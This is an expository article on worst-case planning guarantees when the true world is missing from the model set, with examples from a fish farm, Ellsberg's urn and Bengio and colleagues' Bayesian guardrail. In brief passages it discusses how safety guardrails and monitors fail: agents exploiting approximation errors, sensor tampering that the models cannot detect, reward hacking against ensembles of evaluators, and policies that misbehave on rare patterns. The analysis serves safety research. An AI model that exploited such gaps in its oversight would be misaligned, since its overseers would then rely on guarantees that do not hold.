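# Worst-case guarantees when the true world is missing from the set of models

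## What a worst-case guarantee over a set of models says

Worst-case planning is a way to choose actions when nobody knows exactly how the world will respond. The planner takes several models of the world, scores each candidate plan by how well it would do on average under each model, and picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. If one of the models is true, the chosen plan will do at least as well on average as its lowest score. If none is true, the plan will do that well only if at least one model gives it a score no higher than its actual average result. Statisticians, economists and control engineers have long studied this rule, and some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind for capable AI systems.

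### World models, policies and values

A *world model* is a mathematical description that predicts, perhaps with probabilities, what follows from each action. A fish farmer's model might take the amount of feed and the water temperature and return a probability for each possible harvest. A *policy*, or plan, is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible history of observations. For example, the farmer's policy might be to feed the fish twice a day but halve the feed for a week whenever the oxygen drops, and giving them this morning's feed would be a single action under that policy. The *true environment* is the process that actually produces the consequences, here the real water, fish and market, whether or not any model describes it.

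The *value* of a policy under a model is the average result that the model predicts for it, on a scale where higher is better, such as the farm's expected profit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the standard definition for problems that unfold in steps. If step $t$ brings a reward $r_t$, the value is the expected sum of $\gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let $V(\pi, m)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, and let $V(\pi, e)$ be its true value, the average result that the true environment $e$ produces. The true value is the one that matters, but a planner has no access to it and can in principle compute only $V(\pi, m)$. A guarantee is meant to bound $V(\pi, e)$ from below.

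### The max-min rule

The *model set* $M$ is the collection of world models that the planner takes into account. Other names for it are uncertainty set, ambiguity set and hypothesis class. The *max-min rule* selects the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{m \in M} V(\pi, m)$$

If one plan scores 3 and 10 under two models and another scores 4 and 5, the rule selects the second because its worst score is 4, while the first plan's is 3. Researchers in robust control, the branch of engineering that uses this rule, have built sets of models in several ways. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) traces this work from Givan and colleagues in 2000, who put upper and lower bounds on rewards and transition probabilities, to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013, who built confidence regions from observed data.

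A max-min planner can still learn as it goes, which is why a policy has to cover whole histories. Grand-Clément gives a small example with two actions and two models. Under one model, the first action always leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0. Under the other model, the outcomes are reversed. After each visit, the process returns to the start. A planner that must behave the same way every time can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its worst-case value is about 2.4. A planner that chooses at random once, sees which state follows, and then repeats or switches gets about 4.3 under either model. But it has learned only which of the two models to use, and if both actions actually lead to the bad state, its true value is 0.

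The uncertainty is often about the probabilities themselves. A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution can be justified. A set is closed if it includes its boundary and convex if it includes every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* credits the term to Levi and compares such a set to a committee, with each distribution representing one member's opinion.

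The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, which Formenti (2026) describes in detail in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a chance of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the rule selects red. It is 2/3 for a bet on "black or yellow" and 1/3 for a bet on "red or yellow", so the rule selects "black or yellow". Many people make the same two choices, though no single probability for black could justify both. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility.

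### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety proposals depend on guarantees of this sort. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking an AI system's outputs using three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable by assigning a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. A verifier proves or estimates that number, and the policy passes if the result lies in a permitted range. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, where the specification rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. Their formal definition allows the world model to return a set of distributions, such as a credal set, for each state and action. The verifier's proof holds relative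 to the world model, so they also require the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

### The guarantee and its assumption

Suppose that the true environment is in the model set. Then for every policy $\pi$,

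$$V(\pi, e) \ge \min_{m \in M} V(\pi, m)$$

The minimum cannot exceed $V(\pi, e)$, because $V(\pi, e)$ is one of the values over which it is taken. This inequality holds for any policy, regardless of how the planner chose it. Maximising only selects the policy with the highest minimum.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the model set. For a Bayesian planner, which spreads probability over its models and updates on evidence, the prior must also give the true environment more than zero probability. Ellsberg's urn is realizable by construction, because the player knows that every ball is red, black or yellow. *Misspecification* means that the true environment is not in the model set. If 10 of the 60 unknown balls were green, every distribution in the credal set would be wrong. Formenti distinguishes misspecification from ambiguity, which is doubt about which model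 in the set is correct when one of them is. In Formenti's view, people making serious decisions about war, health or the economy can seldom be confident that the set contains the truth.

In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues write that decision theorists since Wald in 1950 have often assumed that the correct model is among those the decision maker posits. They call a plain max-min planner "misspecification neutral" because it gives no weight to distributions outside its set. Their alternative takes the minimum over all distributions, with an added penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the set. If the penalty is infinite everywhere outside the set, the result is the ordinary max-min rule.

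In practice the assumption comes with a probability or a margin. Grand-Clément points out that if a planner builds its set from random observations of a fixed environment, the chosen policy reaches its promised worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the truth. With a 95% confidence region, the guarantee therefore holds with at least 95% probability, provided that the statistical assumptions behind the region hold. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) takes all models within a distance $\rho$ of an estimated one and describes the resulting worst-case value as a lower bound on the true value, which is correct if the real error is no larger than $\rho$. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for long plans. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification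 in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. In each case, the claim about the real world depends on a number that comes from outside the guarantee (the confidence level, $\rho$ or $\epsilon$).

### When the guarantee fails

Grand-Clément's result is stated with "at least" because a set of models can exclude the truth and still give a valid lower bound. The same misspecified set can give a guarantee that holds for one bet and fails for another. In the urn with ten green balls, every distribution in the set is false, but a bet on red still wins with the guaranteed probability of 1/3. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 5/9, which is less than the guaranteed 2/3.

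Suppose some model in the set attains the lowest value for $\pi$, as happens in any finite set. The floor for $\pi$ then holds if and only if at least one model satisfies $V(\pi, m) \le V(\pi, e)$, meaning that it does not overestimate the policy's value. This condition is called *coverage*. Without it, every model in the set overestimates the policy's value, which is called a *shared error*. The floor therefore fails exactly when there is a shared error. A false model does not invalidate the floor if it, or another model in the set, underestimates the value of the chosen policy.

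Petrik and Russell (2019) applied this in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. They wanted reliable lower bounds from limited data, and thought confidence regions were too conservative because a region that contains the truth gives a valid bound for every policy, when only the chosen policy needs one. For each state and action, they worked out which transition probabilities would be pessimistic enough, given the data and the values of the possible next states. They then proved that a model set gives a safe bound, at the required confidence, if and only if it includes at least one of these. They tested this with a single action, five possible next states and 200 simulated datasets per sample size, aiming for a bound that would fail 5% of the time. The bounds from confidence regions never failed, which suggests they were more cautious than necessary. Petrik and Russell's own sets gave tighter bounds,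 which failed at about the intended rate.

The prior still had to contain the truth, even though the model set no longer did, because Petrik and Russell compute how much pessimism is enough from a Bayesian posterior. In this test, they drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the method used.

### A fish farm with a new feed

Suppose a planner runs a fish farm and has three world models. It compares the farm's usual plan with one that uses a new feed additive. The additive contains a toxin that none of the models includes.

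| | Usual plan | Plan with the additive |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 8 |
| Model B | 6 | 9 |
| Model C | 7 | 9 |
| Lowest value | 5 | 8 |
| True value | 6 | −20 |

The max-min rule compares the plans' worst-case values, 5 for the usual plan and 8 for the additive, and picks the additive. This supposedly guarantees 8, but the farm gets −20. The set of models has coverage for the usual plan, since models A and B rate it no higher than 6. It has no coverage for the additive, because even the most cautious model's value is 28 too high.

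Averaging the models or checking how much they disagree would not have revealed the problem. A planner that weighted the models equally would score the plans 6 and about 8.7 and make the same choice. The models' predictions also vary less for the additive plan than for the usual one, so anyone who used this spread to measure doubt would have trusted the additive plan more.

The penalty of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues may not help here either. In its most tractable form it measures distance by relative entropy, which is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the model rules out. If the toxin has probability zero in all three models, the planner still ignores it. A probability of one in a thousand in just one model could be enough for the planner to take the toxin into account. If that model otherwise predicts 9 for certain and the penalty weight is 2, the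 criterion would rate the new plan at about −6.

Suppose the plain max-min planner also has a fourth model, in which the additive feeds algae, the algae use up the oxygen at night, and some of the fish suffocate. This model scores the usual plan 6 and the new plan −3. The suffocation would not happen on the real farm, and the model leaves out the toxin, as the others do. But the lowest values for the usual and new plans are now 5 and −3, so the rule keeps the usual plan. The guaranteed value is 5, and the actual value is 6.

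The fourth model overrates the additive by 17, so it does not cover that plan. It only had to bring the additive's lowest value below 5 for the rule to choose a plan the set does cover. If it had scored the additive at 6, the rule would still have chosen the additive, with a guarantee of 6 and an actual result of −20. And if the additive had been harmless and worth 9, the model's false prediction of algae would have left the farm 3 worse off.

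## How the proofs use the assumption that the true world is in the set

A planner that learns from experience drops models that fit the data badly, and an unlucky run of observations could make it drop the true one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that this seldom happens and use the result to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. The guardrail holds a countable set of world models, which they call theories. Each model predicts both what the agent will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm.

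They introduce the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. A vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm any member gives, it can't underestimate the danger. This is the max-min guarantee again, with a maximum over harm in place of a minimum over value. The proofs add a way to decide which members' estimates should still count.

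### Why the true model seldom loses its place

The guardrail starts with a prior probability $P(i)$ for each model $i$. After the observations $z_{1:t}$, Bayes' rule gives the model's *posterior*, its probability in the light of the data:

$$P(i \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(z_{1:t})}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z_{1:t})}$$

$P_i(z_{1:t})$ is the probability that model $i$ gave to the observations $z_{1:t}$, and $i^*$ is the true model. The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior probability, $1/P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})$.

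Suppose two models of a fair coin have equal priors. The true model gives heads a probability of 1/2, and its rival gives heads 9/10. The inverse of the true model's posterior starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior falls to about 0.36 and the inverse rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to about 0.83 and the inverse falls to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average inverse after one toss is still 2. Bengio and colleagues prove that the inverse never rises on average, however many rivals there are and whatever they predict. Updating divides the inverse by the probability that the true model gave to the observation. Because that model is true, averaging over the possible observations multiplies by the same probability, and the two cancel.

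A result from 1939, Ville's inequality, does the rest. If a positive quantity doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. (A share that nobody can expect to profit from has at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying its price by twenty.) So with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times,

$$P(i^* \mid z_{1:t}) \ge \delta\,P(i^*)$$

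The observations don't have to be independent of one another, so the agent can change its behaviour as it learns.

The cancellation fails if neither model is true. Suppose the coin really lands heads 80% of the time. Then the fair-coin model's inverse posterior averages 2.48 after one toss, and its posterior goes to zero in the long run. A false model's posterior has no guaranteed lower bound above zero, even if that model is the only one in the set that predicts some danger.

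### The cautious set and the rule for rejecting actions

The guardrail uses only the models that are still plausible. It ranks them by posterior and keeps a model if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that model and all those above it. With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 keeps the top two. The third model is excluded because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the combined posterior of the top three. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 includes the third model, and lowering it to 0.02 includes all four.

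Any model with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in this cautious set, because the combined posterior never exceeds 1. So if $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. While it is in the set, the true chance of harm from any proposed action is no higher than the highest chance that any model in the set predicts. The guardrail therefore rejects an action if any of these models predicts a chance of harm above a chosen threshold $C$.

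For 95% confidence and a prior of one in a million on the true model, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.05 × 0.000001, or 5 in 100 million. With $\alpha$ that low, 20 million equally plausible models would all stay in the cautious set, and any one of them could block an action. If the prior on the true model is zero, $\alpha$ would have to be negative, but it must be positive by definition, so no choice of $\alpha$ gives a guarantee. More data can't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so the posterior stays at zero.

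The prior on the true model is also unknown, because knowing it would require knowing which model is true. Whoever sets $\alpha$ is in effect assuming that this prior is greater than $\alpha/\delta$.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that needs no cautious set. The bound is the largest product of any model's posterior and predicted harm, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$. With the figures above, a model with a posterior of one in a thousand that predicts a one in a thousand chance of harm would raise the bound to 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed process, they also show that, from some point on, the model with the largest product never understates the danger. But the proof doesn't establish when that point comes, and an agent that adapts its behaviour doesn't produce independent data.

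### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine that they call an exploding bandit. At each of up to 25 steps, the agent pulls one of ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. An arm earns one point for each of its features that is on a hidden list, plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, set near the average reward to expect from the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion, as when profit conflicts with safety.

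There were 1,024 candidate models, one for each possible hidden list, and they all began with the same probability. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail:

| Guardrail | Rejects an action if the chance of harm exceeds $C$ according to |
|---|---|
| Cautious set | any model in the set, for various values of $\alpha$ |
| Largest product | the model with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm |
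| Posterior average | the average prediction, weighted by the posterior |
| "Cheating" | the true model, which this guardrail knows |

With $\alpha$ near 0, the cautious-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The largest-product guardrail was about as conservative as the cautious set with a low $\alpha$. Even the cheating guardrail lost many episodes at $C = 0.1$ because small risks add up. A run of 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk of death kills the agent about 93% of the time.

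Each candidate's prior was 1/1,024, so 95% confidence needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The formal guarantee thus seems to apply only when $\alpha$ is so small that the agent does hardly anything. In a further test without rejections or deaths, the cautious set with a large $\alpha$ overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires, but this was because of the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, it usually underestimated harm.

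The simulator drew the hidden list from the same 1,024 possibilities, so the true model was always among the candidates. The experiment therefore measures what is lost through caution when the assumption holds, but doesn't test what happens when the true model is missing. Such a test could give an untried arm an eleventh feature, worth 2 points, that no candidate includes. If the candidates put the arm's average reward 2 points below the threshold, the predicted chance of an explosion would be about 2%, while the real chance would be 50%.

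### Open problems and later work

The paper ends with six open problems. Several are about computation, such as how to estimate the posteriors and how to find a cautious model quickly enough. Another is excessive caution, because some simple model that fits all the data may classify a harmless action as harmful.

The problem most closely related to the true world being missing from the set is that a complete model of the world would be too large to use. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the ones people come up with when they imagine what could go wrong before a risky decision. They add that this might remove the need for a prior that gives weight to a single model of everything. They also raise the problem of approximation error, since a neural network would have to estimate the quantities in the bound and would sometimes get them wrong.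 The agent that proposes the actions might learn to exploit those errors.

Two follow-ups from 2026 keep the assumption. One of them, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look poor. The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of models, and the true environment must have a positive weight $w$. The bound on how far the agent can fall behind its mentors has terms proportional to $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of one in a million, $\ln(1/w)$ is about 14, much smaller than the factor of a million in the guardrail's $\alpha$. For a weight of zero, it is still infinite.

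Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training an AI system to approximate a Bayesian posterior and using it as a guardrail. They require at least one correct model in the set, and support this by pointing out that their models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it measures danger with the posterior's probabilities rather than the real ones. If the posterior gave almost no weight to the toxin in the fish farm's additive, a predictor that approved the additive would add almost nothing to the measured risk. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), their nonprofit,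 LawZero, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### What Bayesian learning does when the truth is absent

Statisticians have worked out where the posterior goes when no model is true. The relevant measure is *relative entropy*, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true environment $e$ and a model $m$ it is

$$D(e \,\|\, m) = \sum_z P_e(z) \log \frac{P_e(z)}{P_m(z)}$$

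This measures how much better the true probabilities predict the data than the model does, as an average difference in log probability per observation. It is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that with random samples from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates near the models with the lowest relative entropy. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the version for a discrete list of models. Each must have a positive prior and a finite relative entropy, and one must be closer to the truth than all the others. The conditions are more delicate for larger sets. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior isn't enough. Bengio and colleagues remark that their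 convergence result for independent data adapts in the same way, with the closest models replacing the true one.

However, the model that best fits the data may not be the most accurate about harm. The fish farm's fourth model, in which the additive feeds algae, was false but kept the planner away from the toxic additive. Suppose that the oxygen in the water drops on 30% of nights with the usual feed. The fourth model predicts 50% and the other three predict 25%, so their relative entropies from the truth are about 0.082 and 0.006. If all four start with equal priors, the odds of any of the three against the fourth will typically be about 2,000 to 1 after 100 nights. After a little over 200 nights, the fourth model's posterior typically falls below 5 in 100 million, and the model drops out of even the very inclusive cautious set described above. The additive's lowest value is then 8 again,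 and the planner buys it. All the evidence against the fourth model came from nights on the usual feed, which provided no information about the additive.

Relative entropy also gives little weight to rare events. If a disaster has a true chance of one in a thousand each night, a model that puts the chance at one tenth of that has a relative entropy of about 0.0014. That is less than a quarter of the relative entropy of a model that predicts oxygen drops on 25% of nights when the true rate is 30%. A model that gives the disaster zero probability has infinite relative entropy, but the data show the error only once the disaster happens. If every model gives it zero probability, as with the toxin, all the likelihoods then fall to zero and Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

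The posterior may not converge either. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and two models that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The log of the odds between them is a random walk, so it swings back and forth for ever. Suppose the models give heads 60% and 40%. After 10,000 tosses, heads could easily be 100 ahead, and the odds in favour of the 60% model would then be about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. Later, the odds will favour the 40% model just as strongly.

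Observations can't distinguish between some models that differ only on harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a model that correctly predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both models fit equally well and the odds between them don't change. If the sensors fail, the model of the recordings fits the data better. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious set will very probably contain both models until the first failure. An agent can then avoid tampering with the sensors if the true model counts tampering as harm, but it loses this protection if the true model is missing from the set.

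### Good performance inside a class and outside it

A planner that does well on every model in a large set can still do badly in worlds just outside it, as simple counterexamples show. In one, an agent chooses action X or Y at each turn and then sees a 0 or a 1. X gives a loss of 0 and Y a loss of 1, and the choice has no effect on what the agent sees, so the agent should always play X. The model set contains only bandit worlds, in which the chance of seeing a 1 may depend on the current action but not on earlier turns.

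A policy could play Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switch permanently to X when the pattern breaks. In a bandit world the pattern soon breaks, so the policy plays Y at most about 2.2 times on average, whatever the chance of a 1. That is negligible over a long life, so the policy does nearly as well as possible on every model in the set. But in a world that always alternates between 0 and 1, it plays Y forever and incurs the highest possible loss on every turn.

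Adding models fixes this case. Suppose the set contains every machine with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A machine with two hidden states can produce 010101, so a policy that does well on the whole set can't keep playing Y when the observations alternate. But it can still keep playing Y on another sequence, which has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. (A number is square-free if no square above 1 divides it, so the zeros come at 4, 8, 9, 12 and so on.) Each machine in the set gives this sequence a vanishing probability of continuing, so playing Y while it lasts barely hurts the policy's performance on any model. Yet the sequence's rule takes one line to state, and a real process could follow it.

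These policies look contrived, and the examples show only that the guarantee permits them, not that training would produce one. The weakness needn't depend on an exact match, since a policy that tolerates up to $\sqrt{n}$ repeated symbols in $n$ turns still does well in every bandit world. The problem is regular patterns that are natural in the real world but almost impossible under every model. A random string that happens to trigger the weakness is not a concern, because a real environment would also be unlikely to produce it.

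A planner that maximises its expected value exactly, rather than only doing well on each model, has a partial defence. If all its models agree that actions don't affect observations, and at least one gives every finite sequence nonzero probability, then it never plays Y, because switching to X would always improve its expected score. But this argument depends on every model being right that actions don't affect observations. It fails if some models allow actions to influence what happens next.

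### The chance that the set leaves out the world

A harm bound that assumes coverage therefore gives only part of the risk. Let $K$ be the event that the assumption holds. For the guardrail, this means that the true model is in the set with a prior above $\alpha/\delta$. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid K)\,P(K) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } K)\,P(\text{not } K) \le P(\text{harm} \mid K) + P(\text{not } K)$$

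Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same division for scientific estimates of rare catastrophes. They point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the figure is the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. If that figure is tiny, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. They apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and conclude that its risks were larger than the official estimates.

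For the guardrail, the chance of harm over $n$ approved actions, given $K$, is at most $\delta + nC$. The $\delta$ counts only once because the bound holds at all times together, while each action adds its own $C$. With $\delta$ at 5%, $C$ at 0.1% and 25 actions, this limit is 7.5%. If the developers also think there is a 10% chance that the assumption fails, the limit rises to 17.5%. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.1% and $C$ to 0.001% would lower it to about 10.1%, though the smaller $\delta$ requires an $\alpha$ fifty times smaller. Reducing $\delta$ and $C$ further could not bring the limit below 10%.

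The guardrail can't calculate that 10% itself, because its posterior adds up to 1 over the models it has, which leaves no probability for a world that they all leave out. The developers have to estimate the number some other way, and they can reduce it only by improving or testing the models.

The inequality is also pessimistic because it treats harm as certain whenever the true world is missing from the set. If harm occurred in only one in ten of those cases, the 10% chance that the true world is missing would add only 1% to the probability of harm. How often harm occurs in those cases depends partly on how the planner chooses its plans.

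## Why optimising a plan favours errors that all the models share

When a planner scores many plans with imperfect models and picks the one with the highest score, part of that plan's lead usually comes from error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it arises even if no single estimate is biased. In their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are each worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates all three with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

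The disappointment grows with the number of options, but slowly. The highest error averages 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 equally good options, 4.9 among a million and 6.1 among a billion. A planner quickly reaches such numbers, because two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million sequences.

The max-min rule partly protects the planner from model errors, because a plan needs a high score from every model to win. How much it protects the planner depends on whether the models' errors are independent.

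### What taking the minimum removes

Each model's score for a plan can be written as a sum of three parts:

$$V(\pi, m) = V(\pi, e) + c(\pi) + u_m(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi, e)$ is the plan's true value, $c(\pi)$ is an error that all the models have in common, and $u_m(\pi)$ is model $m$'s own error. In the fish farm, the toxin that every model omits adds to $c$ for the plan with the additive. If one model also gets the price of feed wrong, that adds to its $u_m$. Only the last part differs between models, so

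$$\min_{m \in M} V(\pi, m) = V(\pi, e) + c(\pi) + \min_{m \in M} u_m(\pi)$$

Taking the minimum over the models replaces their individual errors $u_m(\pi)$ with the lowest of them, which is usually negative, but leaves the common error $c(\pi)$ unchanged. If $c(\pi) + \min_m u_m(\pi)$ is above zero, every model overrates the plan and the floor fails.

Suppose a planner chooses among a million equally good plans, and each model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With one model, the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is about 4.9 too high. With ten models whose errors are independent, it picks the plan with the highest lowest score, and that score is only about 0.7 too high. A plan's lowest score is 0.67 too high only if all ten models overrate the plan by at least that much. Each model does this for a quarter of the plans, but all ten do it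 together for only about one plan in a million. If the ten models make identical errors, they are equivalent to a single model, and the chosen plan's lowest score is again about 4.9 too high.

Real sets of models will lie somewhere between these cases. Here each model's total error still has a standard deviation of 1, and what varies is how much of its variance is common to all ten models:

| Common share of the error variance | Overestimate of the chosen plan |
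|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 4.2 |
| 100% | 4.9 |

In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) calculate the exact effect of independent errors in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and estimates how good each action is. Their agent keeps several estimates per action, scores each action by its lowest estimate, and chooses the action with the highest score. If eight actions are equally good and errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best score is on average 0.78 too high with one estimate per action, 0.40 too high with two, 0.13 too high with three, and 0.06 too low with four. With a million actions, bringing the average error close to zero would take about 20 estimates per action. To keep the errors nearly independent, they train each estimate on its own random sample of the agent's experience, but this can't help with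 a hazard that is missing from all of that experience.

Adding models reduces the overestimate more than it improves the choice of plan. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, going from ten models to a hundred cuts the overestimate from 2.8 to 1.9, but the common error of the chosen plan is above 3 in both cases. The extra models mostly lower every plan's score by a similar amount, so the guarantee is lower but the planner is just as likely to choose a plan that all its models misjudge.

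A planner that averaged its models would gain even less. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates how much a panel that averages its judges' scores overrates its favourite among equally good candidates. With a million candidates and half the variance in scores shared by all the judges, ten judges would overrate the winner by 3.6, and adding more judges would never bring this below 3.4.

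### Searching for agreement

The max-min rule in effect penalises plans on which the models disagree. The lowest of ten independent errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so if the models' own errors on a plan have a standard deviation of 2, the plan's lowest score will on average be 3.1 lower than if the models agreed about it. This penalty is often sensible, because models tend to agree about the farm's usual routine, having all been tested on it, and to disagree about things nobody has tried.

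But models also agree when they all leave out the same thing, and the rule treats that agreement the same way. In the million-plan example, suppose that the ten models have independent errors on 999,900 plans but all make the same error on each of the other 100. The best of the 999,900 plans has a lowest score that is about 0.7 too high, while the best of the 100 has a lowest score that is about 2.5 too high. The planner therefore almost always picks from the 100, even though they make up only one plan in 10,000.

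No calculation on the models' scores alone can separate a good plan from one that every model overrates, whether it uses their average, their minimum or their spread. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for AI judges that score a language model's answers, but the argument applies equally to world models that score plans. If we add any function $h(\pi)$ to the true value of every plan and subtract it from the error the models share, all the scores stay the same, so the same scores are consistent with different true values.

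Afrin and Shihab also show that the spread measures only the judges' independent errors. If these errors have variance $\mathrm{Var}(u)$, the expected disagreement among $J$ judges is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$, which doesn't include the variance of the error they share. Measuring the shared error takes outside evidence about true values. With a single yardstick, though, random noise in the yardstick can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Two yardsticks with independent errors would solve this. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice, since they may well make the same mistakes.

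More training against the same models doesn't remove their shared error. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) analyses research agents whose rewards come from a world model instead of real experiments. The bound on their final shortfall has one term for the world model's random noise and another for its bias. Smaller training steps shrink the noise term. The bias term doesn't depend on the size or number of steps, so it stays the same however long training continues.

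### Real differences between plans

Equally good plans are the worst case for broken promises, because nothing but error can separate them. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values differ. If the values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. At two it is 0.21, and at three it is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. (The original paper had given 0.22 for a gap of one, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

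The same holds with many plans. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true value. When one evaluator scores every plan, Arbuzov's formula gives an overestimate $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as large as it would be if the plans were equally good. If true values have the same standard deviation as the errors, $\lambda$ is one half, and the best-scoring of a million plans has a score 3.4 too high but is also 3.4 better than average. If true values have three times the standard deviation of the errors, the score is 1.5 too high and the plan is 13.8 better than average. The worst-case guarantee is false in both cases, even though the planner has chosen a very good plan.

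So selecting for error doesn't harm the outcome if the errors are unrelated to true value and small compared with the real differences between plans. Neither condition held for the fish farm. The additive was the worst plan available, and the same property that made it bad also gave it by far the largest error.

### Heavy tails

Most of the numbers so far are based on normally distributed errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, they can be enormous for a few plans.

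Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what this does to language models trained on human feedback. The training maximises a learned score, which is the true value of an answer plus an error, while a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one, as measured by relative entropy. They prove that this penalty can fail if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, because some policies stay arbitrarily close to the original model and still earn an arbitrarily high average score by very occasionally giving an answer that scores extremely high. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, the answers may be no better than before. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

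A similar result holds without a penalty if we accept every answer that scores above a threshold and then keep raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the accepted answers eventually returns to its level before any selection. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

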